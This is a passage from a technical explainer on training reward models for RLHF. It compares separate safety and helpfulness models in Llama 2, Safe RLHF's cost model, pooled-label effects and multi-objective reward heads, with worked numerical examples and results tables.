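where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the safety scores of the chosen and rejected responses, $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term, and $t_i$ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one.

If two unsafe responses have scores of 3 and 2, the pairwise part of the loss is 0.31 and the classification part, with $\lambda = 1$, is 5.18. If the scores are −2 and −3 instead, the pairwise part is still 0.31, but the classification part falls to 0.18. The classification part allows both responses in a pair to have the same label, unlike the cross-entropy loss in the Skywork comparison.

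Touvron and colleagues trained the safety model with and without the extra term:

| Measure on the safety test set | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, all pairs | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Safe chosen, unsafe rejected | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Both safe | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| Both unsafe | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| Unsafe responses with a score below 0.5 | 73.0 | 90.4 |

The 0.5 in the last row is a score after the sigmoid, so it corresponds to a raw score of zero. Pairwise accuracy rose by less than a point, while the share of unsafe responses scored below 0.5 rose by 17 points. This fits the purpose of the term, which is to set the overall level of the scores, since the pairwise loss leaves that level undetermined. It is weaker evidence that the model got better at recognising unsafe responses. Subtracting a constant from every score would also put more unsafe responses below 0.5, but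 it would do the same to safe responses, and the ablation does not measure how many of those fell below 0.5.

### Testing each model on the other's data

Touvron and colleagues tested both reward models on both kinds of comparison and sorted the results by the strength of the annotator's preference. The table shows pairwise accuracy.

| Test set and model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
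|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data, safety model | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Safety data, helpfulness model | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Helpfulness data, safety model | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Helpfulness data, helpfulness model | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

The overall figures look low partly because many of the pairs are close. As the chatbot improved, annotators marked more and more pairs as negligibly different. GPT-4, asked to choose the better response, scored 58.1% on the safety data and 58.6% on the helpfulness data.

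Each model does better than the other on its own objective, and Touvron and colleagues suggest that tension between the objectives may be why. But the models also trained on different data, and a model usually does better on the kind of data it trained on more, whether or not the objectives conflict. The helpfulness model's training data included a sample of Meta's safety comparisons, and the model scored only 1.7 points below the safety model on the safety test. Only 10% of the safety model's data was helpfulness comparisons, and that model scored 7.0 points below the helpfulness model on the helpfulness test. The models also differ in the extra safety term and in the helpfulness model's margins.

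A fair test of separation would include a single model of the same size trained on all the data, but the comparison has none. The helpfulness model comes closest, and its 62.8% accuracy on the safety data suggests that a single model would lose little on average. It would probably lose more on the clearest cases, the safety pairs with one response rated "significantly better", where the helpfulness model gets 10.1% wrong and the safety model 5.7%. Touvron and colleagues consider accuracy on such pairs the most important for improving the chatbot, so their case for a separate safety model is stronger than the averages suggest.

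The results on Anthropic's public data are similar. On the harmlessness comparisons, the safety model scores 74.7% and the helpfulness model 71.0%, though the safety model had trained on data from the same source. On the helpfulness comparisons, the safety model scores only 55.4%, compared with the helpfulness model's 72.0%. That is still above chance, unlike the scores of the models that Bai and colleagues trained on harmlessness data alone. The helpfulness data that made up 10% of the safety model's training mix may well explain the difference.

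### Joining the two scores

Touvron and colleagues used a rule to turn the two scores into one reward. They had tagged the prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. With $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, both after the sigmoid and so between 0 and 1, the combined score is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a tag or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

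Llama 2 then undoes the sigmoid by taking $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$ and "whitens" the results, which normally means rescaling them to a mean of zero and a variance of one.

The paper's appendix lists safety and helpfulness scores for several responses to a user who wants jokes for a comedy roast. One response, which offers a joke about the victim's wrinkles and a reminder to keep things friendly, scores 0.18 for safety and 0.66 for helpfulness. Another, which declines to write anything offensive and suggests some gentle jokes, scores 0.91 for safety and 0.48 for helpfulness.

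Without a tag on the prompt, both safety scores clear 0.15, so the helpfulness scores decide. The wrinkle joke gets $\log(0.66/0.34) = 0.66$ and the partial refusal gets $\log(0.48/0.52) = -0.08$. With a tag, the safety scores decide, and the two rewards become −1.52 and 2.31. The tag alone reverses the order. The table adds a third response from the same appendix, a joke about someone's mother:

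| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward without a tag | Reward with a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about someone's mother | 0.05 | 0.65 | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| Joke about wrinkles | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.52 |
| Refusal with gentle jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | −0.08 | 2.31 |

The first two responses are almost equally helpful, but without a tag their rewards differ by 3.6 because their safety scores are on opposite sides of the threshold. A small error in the safety score can therefore change the reward greatly.

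Touvron and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.15 using the safety test set. In that set, 89% of the responses scoring below the threshold were unsafe, and they made up 55% of the unsafe responses. If the test set has the same mix of labels as the rest of the safety data, 440 of every 1,000 responses are unsafe. The threshold flags 242 of them, misses 198 and wrongly flags 30 safe ones.

However, the threshold only affects prompts without a tag, and the test set consists of prompts written to provoke unsafe responses. Such responses are much rarer on ordinary prompts, so false alarms will make up a larger share of what the threshold catches unless the safety model also makes far fewer mistakes on harmless responses there. The threshold can also miss unsafe responses. An explanation of how to set up a Ponzi scheme, also printed in the appendix, scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness.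 If its prompt had no tag, the explanation would get a reward of 3.9.

Under this rule, a response's reward can rise when the response becomes less safe. Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt is nearly useless, with a helpfulness score of 0.05. If its safety score is 0.16, the reward comes from the helpfulness score and is −2.94. If its safety score drops to 0.14, the reward comes from the safety score instead and rises to −1.82.

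### No common zero and no common unit

This happens because the rule replaces a score on one scale with a score on another. A pairwise loss does not determine where zero falls on a model's scale, so there is no reason to expect the zeros of two separately trained models to match.

The helpfulness and safety models' scores are in different units. In both models, a gap of 1 between two responses' scores means odds of 2.7 to 1 that an annotator judging that model's objective will prefer the higher-scored response. These odds do not indicate how much helpfulness is worth giving up for safety.

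Suppose a developer adds the raw scores from the two models. One response leads another by 1.0 in helpfulness and trails it by 0.8 in safety, so it wins by 0.2. The developer then retrains the safety model with a margin that doubles the gaps between its scores. The response now trails by 1.6 in safety and loses by 0.6, although the annotators' preferences haven't changed. Dividing each model's scores by their spread on a shared set of responses would remove this dependence on scale, but the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give safety.

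Developers face the same decision outside safety. Lambert describes RLHF as now only one part of training after pretraining, alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answer. If a developer adds a reward of 0 or 1 from such a check to a reward model's score, their relative scales again determine which has more influence.

A threshold depends on the scores' zero point as well as their scale. Adding 1 to every raw safety score would not change the pairwise loss, but it would move a response at −2.5 to −1.5. After the sigmoid, its score would rise from 0.08 to 0.18, crossing Meta's threshold. The classification term helps prevent such a shift because it penalises high scores for unsafe responses. Developers can also use labelled responses to measure how many unsafe ones a threshold catches, then adjust the threshold to suit the scores. The helpfulness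 model has no such labels, so its score of 0.66 for the wrinkle joke does not mean that the joke has a 66% chance of being helpful, even though the scores have the same range as probabilities.

Whitening does not align the two scales either, because it comes after the rule has mixed them. It multiplies all the rewards in a set by the same factor. In the roast example, the gap between the wrinkle joke and the partial refusal is about five times as large with a tag as without one, and whitening preserves that ratio. Touvron and colleagues used whitening to make training more stable and to balance the reward against the penalty for drifting.

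In practice, absolute scores can be more meaningful than the loss guarantees. Touvron and colleagues had three annotators rate responses on a seven-point scale and found that both models' scores agreed well with the ratings overall. They took this as support for using a single score as a measure of quality. Agreement on average doesn't rule out prompts whose scores are all too high or too low, and it doesn't show how many points of helpfulness equal a point of safety.

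This problem does not arise when one model scores two responses to the same request, because which score is higher does not depend on the scale's zero or unit. For example, Touvron and colleagues also generated responses with an added instruction to be safe, and kept such a response only if the safety model scored it above the original.

### Separate models after Llama 2

Meta returned to a single reward model for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes one model that covers different capabilities, trained only on pairs that annotators had marked "significantly better" or "better". Even Llama 2's specialised models had been right at most 66% of the time on the kinds of pair that were discarded.

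*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) also uses two models, basing the helpfulness model on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and the safety model on the 8-billion-parameter version. Each has its own pairwise data, and expert annotators labelled the safety pairs. Separate networks allow a much smaller model for the objective that needs less knowledge, whereas Llama 2's approach required two full-sized models.

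*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses a pairwise loss for its helpfulness model and a pointwise loss for its safety model. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order. The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. The pointwise loss gives the safety score a meaningful zero without an extra term. But the model cannot learn from these labels which of two unsafe responses is worse, or which of two safe ones is better, and in 82% of Llama 2's safety pairs the responses were either both safe or both unsafe.

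*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) also trains a safety model on both classification and pairwise ordering, with the pairs ordered by how serious a violation is. The model ordered test pairs by severity far more accurately than its competitors, but it was the only one trained to do so, and the pairs in two of the three test sets were built the same way as its training data. In ablations, the added severity data accounted for most of the gain in ordering but was not the main source of the gains in classification.

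## Two labels for the same pair in Safe RLHF

Llama 2's annotators judged each pair by either helpfulness or safety. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge every pair by both. In one of their examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a complete, well-organised answer, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The dataset, from a project at Peking University, labels the complete answer as more helpful and the refusal as more harmless.

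Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked three to six responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and the researchers split the rankings into pairs. "Helpful" means only that a response deals well with the request, so accurate instructions for making an illegal drug count as helpful. Dai and colleagues found that people could struggle with the artificial separation of helpfulness from harmlessness, so they wrote guides with examples. They kept only the 70 of roughly 200 candidate annotators who matched the research team's answers at least 90% of the time.

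### What pooled labels lose

Suppose annotators find response A more helpful than B with probability 0.9, and find B more harmless than A with probability 0.9. If half of them judge by each standard and a developer pools the labels, the share that favours A is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

The pooled loss is lowest at a score gap of 0, where it is 0.69. With separate losses, A's score is higher than B's by $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$ in the helpfulness model and lower by 2.2 in the harmlessness model. Each model has a mean loss of 0.33. More labels don't help the pooled model, because the split stays even.

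The pooled result depends on how many annotators use each standard. If 70% of the labels are about helpfulness, A's share and the best gap both rise to 0.66, even though no annotator has changed their mind about either response. A developer with the two separate gaps can still decide how much each objective should count, but the mix of labels determines those weights once they are pooled.

### The voting rule inside the loss

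Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what a pooled loss learns in general. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but that the reward model cannot see, such as the standard the annotator used or who the annotator was. They prove that the Bradley–Terry loss then orders responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. For a prompt with $n$ responses, one can write the Borda count of response $a$ as its average probability of beating another response:

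$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b).$$

Training settles when the upward and downward pushes on each response's score cancel, which happens when the model predicts as many wins for the response as it actually had. The predicted number of wins rises with the score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give each response any score.

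For example, take three responses to a risky request. A is a full answer, B refuses but suggests safe alternatives, and C is a bare refusal. Everyone who judges by helpfulness ranks them A, B, C, and everyone who judges by harmlessness ranks them B, C, A. If 60% of the labels are about helpfulness, the win rates are:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
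| A, full answer | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, refusal with alternatives | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C, bare refusal | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The pooled loss puts B about 0.3 ahead of A, although A wins 60% of their direct comparisons. Without C in the dataset, A would lead B by 0.4. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer sampled. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other option head to head, as A does here.

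Annotators can also exploit the rule. If those who judge by helpfulness falsely rank B below C, B's Borda count drops to 40% and A ranks first.

A pooled loss also doesn't account for how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and lose 1 point of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, but 80% of the labels mark the response without it as better. They prove that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone. Separating helpfulness from harmlessness doesn't solve this, because each of the two losses still pools the views of many annotators.

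Under mild conditions, the learned order still matches the order of average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. The two orders can differ when hidden context favours particular responses, as a safety standard favours refusals.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this by training reward models on HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, or both. They then showed each model pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

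| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model ranked the harmful response higher nearly seven times as often as the harmlessness model did. Keeping the objectives separate would let a developer give the harmlessness score more weight on such prompts.

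For datasets that don't record which standard each annotator used, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. A response that some annotators like and others reject gets a wide distribution. Judging each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution lowered the jailbreak rate to 13.4% for the better of two versions, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. When ordinary scores were used, both versions preferred harmful responses more often than the standard pooled model did, so the improvement came from using the bottom 1%. The 13.4% rate was still well above the 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels.

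### A reward and a cost

Dai and colleagues know which standard each label refers to, so they can train two separate networks, both starting from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The reward model learns its helpfulness score $r$ from the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

The cost model learns harmfulness, so a higher cost means a worse response. Write $C_1$ for the cost of the more harmful response in a pair and $C_2$ for the cost of the less harmful one. Each response also has a sign $s$, which is +1 if annotators marked it unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe. The loss is

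$$L_C = -\log\sigma(C_1 - C_2) - \log\sigma(s_1 C_1) - \log\sigma(s_2 C_2).$$

The pairwise term separates the costs of the two responses, and the sign terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below zero. The pairwise term alone could teach the model which of two unsafe responses is worse, but not that both are unsafe. The classification term in Llama 2's safety model serves the same purpose as the sign terms.

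Dai and colleagues show that the sign terms also fit the Bradley–Terry model. They imagine a response $y_0$ on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0. The probability that an unsafe response is more harmful than $y_0$ is $\sigma(C - 0) = \sigma(C)$, and the probability that a safe response is less harmful is $\sigma(-C)$. Each safety label therefore works like a comparison with $y_0$, without anyone having to write it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the same interpretation and defines a response as safe when its cost is at most 0. Because the boundary response for every prompt has a cost of 0, these comparisons also remove the freedom to shift each prompt's scores by a different constant.

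### One pair in numbers

Suppose A is a full answer to a dangerous request and B is a refusal. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at −0.3. Annotators find A more helpful, so the score gap is 1.5 and the reward loss is 0.20, as in the earlier example with two summaries.

The cost model gives A a cost of −0.5 and B a cost of −2. It correctly ranks A as more harmful, again by a gap of 1.5, so the pairwise part of its loss is also 0.20. But A's negative cost wrongly classifies it as safe, so A's sign term adds $-\log\sigma(-0.5) = 0.97$. B's sign term adds $-\log\sigma(2) = 0.13$, bringing the total loss to 1.30.

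The table compares this with the results for the same two costs if annotators had marked both responses safe or both unsafe. A positive push raises the cost.

| Safety labels | Pairwise part | Sign part | Total loss | Push on A | Push on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| A unsafe, B safe | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.30 | +0.80 | −0.30 |
| Both unsafe | 0.20 | 3.10 | 3.30 | +0.80 | +0.70 |

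The pairwise part is the same in every row, and its pushes of +0.18 on A and −0.18 on B always sum to zero. The sign part can move both costs in the same direction, which is how the model learns their level.

The harmlessness ranking adds information mainly when both responses have the same safety label, because if one is labelled safe and the other unsafe, the labels already imply the order. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a sister dataset from the same university, always ranks safe responses above unsafe ones.

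In the second and third rounds of training, Dai and colleagues also added a penalty of 0.01 times the square of each score to both losses. For the cost model, this discourages extreme values by pulling scores towards the safety boundary.

For a later dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) asked people to grade the safety of responses and counted grades of 3 or below as unsafe. A cost of 0 fell between grades 3 and 4, at the boundary between unsafe and safe. The sign terms are a more likely explanation, since they train the model to put the boundary there, although the paper presents the result as evidence that a model trained with a pairwise loss can judge single responses. The paper's printed cost loss contains only the sign terms, but the text describes them as an addition to the pairwise loss, so the formula is probably incomplete.

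### The cost as a limit

During reinforcement learning, Dai and colleagues maximise the average reward while trying to keep the average cost below a threshold, which they set at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. In effect, the language model trains on $r - \lambda C$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the cost. Training raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the threshold and lowers it when the average is below, so the developer chooses a limit instead of a fixed weight. That limit would be arbitrary if the cost had no meaningful zero.

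The limit applies to the average cost, so individual responses can exceed it. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a threshold of 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for giving no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint.

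Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, for three rounds. The share of responses that annotators marked harmful on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Annotators also rated the final model much more helpful. The researchers collected new comparisons in each round and, from the second round, wrote new prompts to attack the latest model, so the improvement reflects the whole procedure.

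### Agreement and accuracy

Dai and colleagues also had annotators give one overall preference for each pair from the first round, to see whether separate questions make judgements easier. Annotators agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, compared with 61.65% of overall preferences. In quality checks, the researchers' agreement with the annotators was at least 90% with separate questions but below 80% with overall preferences.

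By the same calculation as for InstructGPT, these agreement rates limit a perfect model's accuracy to 81% for helpfulness, 79% for safety and 74% for the overall preference. A reward model can therefore learn more from separate labels than from a single overall one.

However, the advantage may differ between datasets. In BeaverTails, which has 361,903 comparisons for each standard, annotators agreed on 62.39% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons, about as low as the rate for overall preferences in Safe RLHF. They agreed on whether a single response was safe 81.68% of the time.

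The reward and cost models had the following accuracies on test data. The last column is for models trained on a balanced mix of data from all three rounds.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, pairwise accuracy | 78.13 | 75.73 | 77.32 | 73.95 |
| Cost model, pairwise accuracy | 74.47 | 76.07 | 74.17 | 70.44 |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62 | 84.54 | 85.88 | 85.83 |

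After the first round, the cost model became about ten points less accurate at classifying responses, while its pairwise accuracy changed little. The later data probably contained more borderline cases, because the chatbot had already learned to handle most of the original prompts and the researchers were looking for new weaknesses.

### Comparison with a single reward

Dai and colleagues trained a chatbot with ordinary RLHF on the overall preferences. It became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues report a similar experiment. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original Alpaca-7B.

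| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate labels, reward and cost models | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| One overall preference | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| Reward model, cost from the highest of 14 harm classifiers | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Reward model, cost from the average of 14 harm classifiers | 69.43% | 59.07% |

Separate labels outperformed a single label by 20.5 points in helpfulness and 13.9 in harmlessness. The PKU-SafeRLHF experiments by Ji and colleagues found smaller differences on three versions of Alpaca. With separate labels, the win rate against the original model was 3.1 to 5.9 points higher for helpfulness and 0.4 to 5.7 points higher for harmlessness than with a single label. Separate labels did better in both sets of experiments, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

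The models in these comparisons differed in more than their labels. Those with separate labels also had an adjustable weight on harm, $\lambda$, which a single reward does not allow. Dai and colleagues tested the effect of adjusting it by keeping the reward and cost models and fixing $\lambda$ at seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved one objective but worsened the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. Some of the advantage over a single reward therefore seems to come from adjusting $\lambda$ during training.

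The two rows with classifiers suggest that a cost model also needs to learn which of two unsafe responses is worse. However, the 14 classifiers lacked the pairwise term and, unlike the cost model, each covered only one category of harm. Training the same cost model with only the sign terms would be a cleaner test.

### Ratings and pairs together in Pragma-VL

Safe RLHF gives harm the same weight for every prompt at a given point in training. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the balance with the request. It trains chatbots that answer questions about images. The language model GPT-4o rates each response from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and chooses one of five pairs of weights, which range from all helpfulness for an innocent question to all harmlessness for an explicitly dangerous one.

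For a question with some risk, the weights might be 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness. A full answer rated 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness scores $0.3 \times 2 - 0.7 \times 2 = -0.8$. A refusal with useful guidance, rated 0 and 2, scores 1.4. For an innocent question only helpfulness counts, so the full answer would score 2 and the refusal 0. Wen and colleagues ask for each judgement five times, take the most common ratings, and adjust the weights at random to reflect how much the ratings varied.

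The reward model has parallel heads on one network for helpfulness, harmlessness and the weighted score. With $r_w$ for the weighted score, $r_k$ for each of the three outputs and $t_k$ for its target, the loss is

$$L = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma\left(r_w(x,y_c) - r_w(x,y_r)\right) + \alpha\sum_k \left(r_k(x,y) - t_k\right)^2.$$

$\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts, and Wen and colleagues average each part over a different set of training examples. The pairwise part mostly uses pairs whose weighted scores are far apart and acts directly only on the weighted head. The helpfulness and harmlessness heads learn from the ratings, which fix the zero and unit of both scores, so neither score needs a sign term.

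Wen and colleagues compared this design with two alternatives. The first has a single head that predicts only the weighted score, also trained with a pairwise and a squared-error loss. The second, a sequential design, trains the helpfulness and harmlessness heads, freezes them and then trains a small network to combine their outputs. The table shows pairwise accuracy on pairs whose labelled scores differ by at least 2 points.

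| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | | | 79.1 |
| Sequential | 92.6 | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| Parallel | 94.6 | 92.6 | 96.3 |

Learning the two objectives alongside the weighted score raised that score's accuracy by 17.2 points over the single head. This is the most direct evidence here that separate labels help a network learn even when the developer wants only one score. But the test is easy in other ways, because it leaves out close pairs and uses labels from GPT-4o rather than people.

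Wen and colleagues attribute the sequential model's lower accuracy to errors passed on from the frozen heads. Another explanation is that the combining network, as they describe it, receives only the two scores. It would then have no direct information about whether a question is innocent or dangerous, so it could not learn when to change the weights.

They also offer a proof that the parallel design has lower error than both alternatives. For errors in pairwise preferences, the proof is incomplete because it shows only that an upper bound on the error falls, which does not guarantee a lower error.

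Another ablation varied the training stages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the chatbot that Pragma-VL improved. Before reinforcement learning, the full system trains the image-processing part of the network to group images by risk, then trains the whole chatbot on example answers. The first two columns show how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers on BeaverTails-V, a benchmark with images. The last column shows how often jailbreak attacks succeeded on another benchmark.

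| Training stages | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image grouping and example answers | 58.70 | 65.53 | 41.13 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.50 | 65.13 | 38.77 |
| Example answers, then reinforcement learning | 62.41 | 64.17 | 37.67 |
| All stages | 62.65 | 67.91 | 31.66 |

The full system did best on all three measures. Wen and colleagues also ran a version of Safe RLHF for images with their own reward models, which scored 46.85 for helpfulness and 57.72 for harmlessness, with 43.20% of attacks succeeding. Pragma-VL did better even with reinforcement learning alone, so the extra preparation doesn't explain the whole difference. Wen and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the single-head reward model, so it is unknown how much of that model's 17-point accuracy deficit would show up in a chatbot's answers.

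## One network with a score for each objective

Safe RLHF trains a full network for each objective. This is manageable for two objectives, but twenty would take a lot of compute and memory, so systems with many objectives usually share one network, as Pragma-VL does. The network computes one representation $h(x,y)$ of the prompt and response, and a separate head turns it into the score $r_k(x,y)$ for each objective $k$. A linear head adds only a few thousand weights. Training on labels for one objective also changes the representation that all the other heads use. This helps when the objectives draw on the same knowledge, and can hurt when they require conflicting changes to the representation.

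Annotators rarely have time to judge every pair on every objective, so the loss has to cope with missing labels. The usual way is a mask. If $\ell_k$ is the pairwise loss for objective $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 when the pair has a label for it and 0 when it doesn't, the loss on the pair is

$$L = \frac{1}{\sum_k z_k} \sum_k z_k\, \ell_k.$$

### Three labels out of 21 in VL-MDR

In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built VL-MDR, a reward model for chatbots that answer questions about images. It has 21 objectives, such as object counting, common-sense reasoning and privacy. They started from 414,200 pairs in seven public datasets and had three large models pick the three most relevant objectives for each question. The same models then compared the two responses on those three objectives and overall. Chen and colleagues kept the roughly 321,300 pairs on which all three models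 agreed with the original overall label.

The pairwise loss is a hinge loss with a margin of 0.3, plus a squared error for ties:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; 0.3 - \Delta) & \text{if one response is better},\\ \Delta^2 & \text{if they tie.} \end{cases}$$

VL-MDR averages this loss over the three labelled objectives. To get one reward, it uses two more heads that read only the question and the image. One predicts which objectives are relevant, and the model keeps the top three. The other gives those three positive weights $\alpha_k$ that add up to 1. The reward is

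$$R(x,y) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma(r_k(x,y)).$$

A second pairwise loss uses the same formula to compare the two rewards with the overall label. A third loss trains the relevance head. The three losses have equal weight.

### One missing label and two in conflict

A smaller example with three objectives shows which parameters receive gradients. A user asks how many people are in a photo and where they are standing. Response A counts the people correctly but confuses their positions, and response B gets the positions right but miscounts. Nobody has compared the responses on privacy. Suppose the representation has only two numbers, (0.4, 0.5) for A and (0.2, 0.3) for B.

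| Objective | Head weights | Score of A | Score of B | Better response | Score gap | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 | A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Position | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.3 | B | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Privacy | (2, 1) | 1.3 | 0.7 | No label | | Masked | 0 |

The average over the two labelled objectives is 0.3. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the two losses would be 0.60 and 0.80, and the pushes would be 0.45 and 0.55.

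The mask matters because VL-MDR records a tie as 0. If a developer also stored missing labels as 0 and forgot the mask, the missing privacy label would be treated as a tie, with a loss of $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Training would pull the two privacy scores together with a strength of 1.2, which is stronger than the effect of either real label.

Averaging over two objectives halves each update. The counting head's weights change by a multiple of $\tfrac12(h_A - h_B) = (0.1, 0.1)$, the position head's weights change by the same multiple of $(-0.1, -0.1)$, and the privacy head's weights don't change.

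The shared layers get a gradient from both labels, which pushes A's representation in the direction (0.5, −0.5) and B's in the opposite direction. After a step of 0.1, with the heads held fixed, the representations are (0.45, 0.45) and (0.15, 0.35). A's lead in counting has grown from 0.2 to 0.3, and its mistaken lead in position has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.1. But A's lead in privacy has also grown, from 0.6 to 0.7, although the pair has no privacy label. The mask keeps the missing label from changing the privacy head's weights, but the head's scores still change when the shared layers do.

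The two conflicting labels don't interfere here because the heads use different numbers. If both heads used only the first number, the gradients on the shared layers would cancel exactly, and only the heads could learn from the pair. A shared network must therefore be able to represent the objectives separately.

Now suppose that the overall label favours A and that the weights are 0.7 for counting and 0.3 for position. The rewards are 0.606 and 0.557, so the overall loss is $0.3 - 0.049 = 0.251$. This loss pushes both of A's scores up, including the position score, even though the position label went against A. The upward push on the position score is only 0.07, against 0.5 downwards from the position label, so the net push on that score is downwards for now.

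The balance changes later in training. The hinge loss on an objective falls to zero once the right response leads by 0.3. The overall loss requires a gap of 0.3 after the sigmoid, which means a raw gap of at least 1.24 on some objective. The specific labels therefore mostly determine the order of the scores, while the overall label has more influence on their size. The overall label also shifts the weights towards objectives on which the overall winner has the larger lead.

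### What the separate labels added

Chen and colleagues trained five versions on the same 200,000 pairs and tested them on VL-RewardBench, a set of pairs about images. The last column weights the benchmark's three categories equally.

| Version | Accuracy | Average of categories |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 64.55 | 60.87 |
| 21 scores, no pairwise labels per objective | 68.72 | 65.94 |
| 7 broader objectives | 67.12 | 64.20 |
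| 21 objectives, no selection by question | 69.77 | 68.51 |
| Full VL-MDR | 70.81 | 69.96 |

Two thirds of the accuracy gain over a single score came without pairwise labels for the objectives. Those labels added another 2.1 points, and selecting objectives by question added 1.0. Adding heads and making their weights depend on the question apparently helps even when the only pairwise label is the overall one. These are single results with no estimate of chance variation, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

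The effect may be modest partly because the labels seldom conflict. Before filtering, all three specific judgements matched the overall one for 64.3% of the pairs. About 15% of the specific judgements differed from the overall one, and at least two fifths of those were ties rather than contradictions. The models gave the specific and overall judgements in answer to the same request, which may have made the judgements agree more than those of separate annotators would.

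When trained on all the data, VL-MDR scored 73.06 on VL-RewardBench, barely ahead of Skywork-VL-Reward, which gives a single score and reached 72.98. It led the other open reward models on Multimodal RewardBench with 69.0. But having a score for an objective doesn't guarantee that the model judges it well. A tenth of VL-MDR's objective labels concerned safety and ethics, yet its safety accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench was 51.2%, close to guessing, while another reward model reached 92.9%.

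The extra heads added 0.25% to the network's size and almost nothing to its running time. When Chen and colleagues used VL-MDR to select training pairs for direct preference optimisation, the resulting chatbot did about as well as one trained on pairs selected with Skywork-VL-Reward. The separate scores are therefore useful mainly because they let a developer see which objective lowered a reward.

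### Small heads on a frozen network in TASTE

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers compare posters, logos and other designs made by four image generators, using nine criteria such as typography, colour harmony and whether the layout matched the request. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts with six pairs per prompt, for a total of 4,320 pairs, and five designers judged each pair. Because each pair was labelled on only one criterion, the dataset cannot show how often the criteria conflict.

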